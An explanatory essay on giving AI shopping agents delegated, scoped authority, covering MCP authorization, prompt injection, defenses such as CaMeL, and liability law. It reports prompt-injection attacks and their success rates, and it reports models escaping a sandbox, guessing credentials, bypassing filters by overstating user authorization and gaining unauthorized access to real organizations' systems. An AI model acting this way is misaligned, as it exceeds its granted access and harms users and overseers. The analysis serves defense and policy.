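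The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) required MCP servers to tell clients which authorization server to use, and required clients to name the MCP server for which they wanted a token. A malicious server could then no longer use a token meant for itself at other servers, as long as those servers checked whom the token was for. The revision also barred MCP servers from passing a client's token on to other services.

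Before its November 2025 revision, MCP relied on a method that let any client register itself with a server and obtain credentials. South called this a critical security flaw because it produced large numbers of anonymous clients. The revision made a different method its preferred one: a client identifies itself by a web address where its developer publishes the client's details. The revision also let a client start with few permissions and request more when a task needed them.

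These revisions still left many decisions to server developers. Authorization remained optional, and each server defined its own scopes, so "read" on one might cover much more than "read" on another. South also pointed out that MCP had not fully standardized how a server logs in to the service behind it, such as Salesforce or GitHub. A developer could follow the rules for connecting a client to the MCP server and still connect that server to the customer database with a key that grants full access.

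### What the identity vendors say

Companies that sell identity software also want agents to have separate identities. WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) notes that a log that names only the user would look the same if a script or a thief had made the request. IBM's product page *Agentic AI identity management* makes a similar point about investigating incidents. Okta and Microsoft argue that a company should manage agents much as it manages employees' accounts, so that an administrator can see who is responsible for an agent, limit its access and switch it off. 1Password's *NIST and AI agents* (2026), by DePriest, Wang and Malnick, treats agent identity as several problems, including identifying, enrolling and authenticating agents.

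All of these companies sell the remedy they recommend. Their point about logs is still right, because it follows from how sessions and tokens work, and NIST, which has nothing to sell, agrees. But NIST took the topics of its August post partly from public comments on its concept paper, and 1Password was one of the companies that responded. The standards work also overlaps with the industry. Kasselman and colleagues work for Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, and WorkOS supported South's white paper by contributing South's working time. This is normal for technical standards, but it makes the agreement among these sources weaker evidence than it looks.

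The vendors' argument also applies better to employers than to shops. An employer can require every agent on its systems to have a registered identity, but a shop can only make customers register their agents by turning unregistered agents away.

### Sign-ins, tracking and approvals

South and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is inconvenient, comparing it to setting up a new email program, where the user has to log in to one service after another. An agent could skip some of these logins by presenting its delegation token directly, but the service would then have less assurance that the token was still valid. Cross-App Access reduces the number of logins for employees, whose employer already runs a common sign-on system, but it would help a shopper with accounts at ten unrelated stores much less.

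Privacy is a harder problem. If Google vouches for a user's agent at every site, Google can see where the agent goes and use that to build a profile. South and colleagues suggest giving each site a different pseudonym for the same user, but this does more to stop sites from comparing records than to stop the provider from tracking the agent. Verifiable credentials, another existing standard, would help more because the user or agent holds a signed statement and shows a site only the parts it needs, without going through the provider each time. However, developers have less experience renewing and cancelling these credentials at scale.

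Narrow scopes suit errands like buying shoes, but "sort out my trip to Lisbon" could involve a calendar, an airline, two hotels and an email to a colleague, and the user can't list all of that in advance. Granting everything the agent might need hardly limits it. The agent could instead ask for permission as it goes, but South expects people to face thousands of such requests as agents spread, and to start approving them by reflex.

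South and colleagues propose using fixed rules for routine actions and asking the user only about rare or sensitive ones. NIST mentions "flight plans", which the user approves before the agent acts. Both should reduce the number of prompts, though people may skim a long plan the way they skim terms of service. Delegation somewhat limits the harm from careless approval. A user who carelessly approves a request to buy shoes for up to $120 authorizes only that purchase, while logging the agent in would give it the whole account.

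The most serious practical objection to scoped authority is that most services don't support it. A shop would have to issue tokens, define scopes, enforce them and explain them to customers, all to support agents it may not want. NIST acknowledges that consumer cases are harder than corporate ones, because a business has little or no control over its customers' agents and may struggle to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at agent credentials that could be bound to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. For now, the easiest way to give an agent access is to leave the browser signed in. NIST concludes that for consumers the "secure path" will also have to be the "easy path", or people will go on sharing their credentials with agents.

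## What changes when an agent is hijacked or makes a mistake

An agent that holds its user's login can cause harm if it misreads a page or if an attacker takes control of it. Supporters of delegation expect narrower authority to limit the damage in both cases, and a verifiable record to establish who is responsible. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

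A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it can't always tell which parts are the user's instructions. Anyone who can put text on a page or in an email can try to give the agent orders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack works, the agent also forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. A separate Anthropic post explains that browser agents are especially exposed because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an attack, and because an agent can take so many actions in a browser.

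The problem is much older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user told it to save some output under the name of the billing file in that directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it had both its own permissions and its user's, and had no way to determine which ones a request entitled it to use.

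Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own permission. If users must give the compiler a key to the output file, someone without a key to the billing file can't make the compiler overwrite that file. A signed-in browser instead attaches the same cookie to the agent's requests, no matter who prompted them. Delegated credentials are closer to Hardy's remedy, although a hijacked agent can still misuse the credentials it holds.

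### How often the attacks work

Anthropic attacked Fable 5.1 ten times in each of 110 browser environments, using attacks the model was certain to encounter. Without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. None succeeded with "auto mode", which scans incoming content for injected instructions and checks the agent's actions before they run.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards | With safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, with safeguards |
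|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

The browser result is good, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they were not tailored to the new model or its safeguards. Even if the 110 environments were a random sample of real attacks, seeing none broken would be statistically compatible with up to about 2.7% of such environments being breakable.

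The coding test shows how much a determined attacker can affect the results. Gray Swan, a security firm, trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, then allowed it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, since real attackers rarely get to rehearse against their target. All the successful attacks without safeguards came after a safety filter had redirected the request to an older model, but the public version of Fable 5.1 also redirects requests this way.

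The best outside comparison is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and AI developers, using attacks from public competitions. It covers coding, tool use and operating a screen, but has no separate browser category. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases overall and 4.1% of those involving a screen. The best model from another company stood at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. (Gray Swan ran these tests, but developers helped to create the benchmark and the figures come from Anthropic's document, so they are only partly independent.)

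Attack success rates depend heavily on which attacks the test includes. The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate against Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September document, which added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, reports 4.8% for the same model.

Models have become much harder to hijack. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt to hijack Opus 4.6 while it operated a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, though it finds the model more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security vendor's benchmark of business tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

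OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. If an instruction planted on a web page works once in a thousand attempts and 100,000 agents read it, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them. The harm to their users depends on what those agents are able to do.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Ordinary software can limit a hijacked agent by checking its actions. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google and Google DeepMind, built a system called CaMeL in 2025 that does this. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but can't use any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each action.

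To buy the shoes, the first model might write a program that searches the shop, picks the cheapest pair in size 42 and orders it to the user's address. The second model would read the product pages and return names and prices. A planted instruction could make the second model return a false price, but couldn't add a step to the program. A policy could also require the delivery address to come from the user, so an address from a web page would never reach the order form.

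Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 629 attack cases. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantee covers attacks that would take actions or send data in violation of the policy, but not attacks that only make a summary misleading. CaMeL also needs nearly three times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process), and someone has to write and maintain the policies.

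Losing seven percentage points for that much protection seems reasonable, at least when a bank account is at stake. But AgentDojo's agents use tools with defined inputs. A browser agent often has to look at a page before it can choose what to click next, which makes it much harder to write the whole program in advance. CaMeL also runs on the agent's side, so a shop would have to trust the AI company's claim that it was in use.

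### What the shoe buyer could lose

The limits that South and colleagues propose can work on the service's side instead, and they too hold when someone tricks the model. For the shoe purchase, the worst case under each arrangement looks roughly like this:

| What the hijacked agent holds | Most it could spend | What it could read |
|---|---|---|
| A full session at the shop | Whatever the saved card and the shop's fraud checks allow | Past orders, addresses and other account details |
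| A token for searching and ordering | The same, until the token expires | The catalogue |
| A $120 mandate and no other way to pay | $120 | Whatever its login or token allows |

The broad token protects the customer's privacy much better than the customer's money, because an hour is enough time to order several expensive things. A full session also allows damage other than spending, such as changing the account's email address, unless the shop asks for the password again. If the agent is working in the user's everyday browser, in the worst case an attacker may also get into the user's webmail and use it to reset passwords elsewhere.

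The mandate gives by far the best protection, but the $120 figure holds only if the shop or a payment company checks the mandate and refuses to accept it twice, and if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent that also has a signed-in session can ignore the mandate and use the saved card. South and colleagues warn that when a third party enforces the limits, its reliability becomes "a critical point of failure".

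A narrow mandate limits what an attacker can gain by fooling the agent, though it doesn't make the agent any harder to fool. It also limits the damage when the agent makes a mistake on its own, such as misreading a price.

### What narrow authority can't stop

An agent can cause harm without exceeding its permissions. A dishonest seller could plant text in a product listing that leads the agent to buy a fake pair for $119. The order would meet every condition of the mandate that a computer can check. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. An agent allowed to read a user's email and send messages could leak the email.

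South and colleagues suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and personal life, so that services can reject actions that cross the boundary, such as using work documents to fill in a personal form. The personal credential would not open work files. But if one agent holds both credentials, a website that receives the form can't easily check where the agent got the information.

An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant it to use, especially if it can get out of its sandbox. Anthropic reports that an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw to read files outside the sandbox, though Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape in controlled tests.

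Training can accidentally encourage a model to seek out credentials. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice environments had rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that the habit had spread to other environments. It removed the faulty environments from later training runs. In fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use also found the model bypassing safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

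More serious cases have occurred outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that Claude models under test gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Those models were taking hacking tests, which are very different from everyday tasks such as shopping. Still, a token's scope limits only what that token can do. If an agent with a narrow shopping token runs on a laptop full of saved passwords, its real authority includes whatever those passwords open. Delegation therefore also requires isolating the agent from the user's other credentials.

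### What the logs can show

Suppose the customer finds a $140 order and says it was a mistake. Under impersonation, the shop's log names only the customer, so the shop can't tell whether the customer or the agent placed the order. The AI company may have a record of what its agent did, but the shop can't see it.

Under delegation, the log also shows which permission the agent used, which helps in a dispute. If that permission was a $120 mandate, the $140 order shows that someone failed to check the limit.

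The log is less useful for the $119 fakes. It would show a valid order within the limit, but not whether the agent made a poor choice or obeyed planted text. To find out, an investigator would need the pages the agent read and the actions the model requested, which the AI company usually has.

### Agency law and the Air Canada chatbot

South and colleagues base their legal argument on the law of agency, which determines when one person (the principal) is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by an act they never authorized if a third party reasonably believed they had authorized it. For example, a supplier who has taken orders from a shop's assistant for years doesn't have to call the owner before each delivery. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation would reduce the need to rely on appearances,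 because the third party could check the authority directly.

This doctrine is an awkward fit for software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the standard summary of the subject, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. And when an AI agent impersonates its user, the shop thinks the customer is ordering, so it has no belief about an agent's authority.

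Delegation could also move some of the risk to the shop. A shop that received a $120 limit and accepted a $140 order would struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority to place it. This is fair, but it gives shops another reason not to accept delegated credentials.

South and colleagues also cite a dispute over Air Canada's chatbot, which had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

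The Air Canada ruling is good legal authority against blaming the software. It is less helpful for shopping agents, because the airline's chatbot spoke for the airline on its own website. A shopping agent acts for the customer but may run on an AI company's computers, and the ruling doesn't help decide which of the two is liable.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviews it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A customer therefore can't get out of a $110 order just because software placed it.

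The state law also covers errors. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one ignores it, the other may be able to undo a transaction in which the procedure would have caught the mistake. South and colleagues see verifiable delegation as a digital version of this procedure. On that reading, a shop that had agreed to check mandates and didn't might have to cancel the $140 order. A second rule protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system and gets no chance to correct it. It fits a customer who types "11" instead of "1" at the shop's checkout, but not one whose own agent made the mistake.

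### When the bank has to refund the customer

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, limits a customer's losses from unauthorized transfers. If a thief uses a lost or stolen debit card, a customer who reports it within two business days of noticing the loss generally owes at most $50. A transfer counts as unauthorized only if someone other than the customer made it without actual authority and the customer did not benefit from it.

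There is an exception for people the customer gave access to. If a customer hands a co-worker a debit card and PIN to withdraw $50 and the co-worker takes $400, the customer bears the whole loss, unless the customer had already told the bank that the co-worker was no longer authorized. The official commentary states this rule, using a family member and a co-worker as examples. The exception doesn't apply to a criminal who got the card through fraud or robbery.

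How this applies to an AI agent is unclear. If the agent is only the customer's tool, a mistaken payment comes from the customer and isn't unauthorized at all. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's assistant, though under a hacking statute. If the AI company counts as a person to whom the customer gave access, the co-worker rule may apply, and the customer again pays for a mistake. (It is also debatable whether letting an agent use a shop login with a saved debit card gives it access to the bank account in the sense the rule intends.)

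A hijacking should be easier for the customer to dispute than an agent's mistake, because the customer never knowingly gave the attacker access. But the bank might answer that the payment came from software the customer had chosen to trust. In a lawsuit over an unauthorized transfer, the bank has to prove that the customer authorized it, so a signed mandate could help the bank defend a $119 charge within the mandate's limit or help the customer challenge a $400 charge above it.

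A different rule covers credit cards and generally limits the customer's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But use by someone with "apparent authority" doesn't count as unauthorized, so the question from agency law applies here too.

### Identifiers for agents

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues argue that governments and companies can't manage the risks of agents without knowing where and how people use them. They propose identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in an interaction, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. If a flaw made one company's assistant easy to hijack, fifty shops might each see a few odd orders. A shared identifier would let the shops trace those orders to the same assistant. Chan and colleagues recognize that this visibility could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that collect the data.

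Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and contract enforcement, will work on AI systems. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt argues that these methods may fail when an agent's decisions are hard to interpret and it works at a speed and scale that no person can follow. A shopping assistant isn't motivated by a bonus, for example, and checking its every step would save the customer little work. Kolt, who co-wrote *Visibility into AI Agents* with Chan, isn't against identifying agents, but thinks they need new rules on liability as well as visibility.

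In the case of the $119 fakes, the customer authorized the purchase, the developer's agent acted on the planted text, and the shop published the listing that contained it. A signed mandate would prove the customer's authorization, but a court, a legislature or the card networks would still have to decide how to weigh that against the developer's and the shop's roles.
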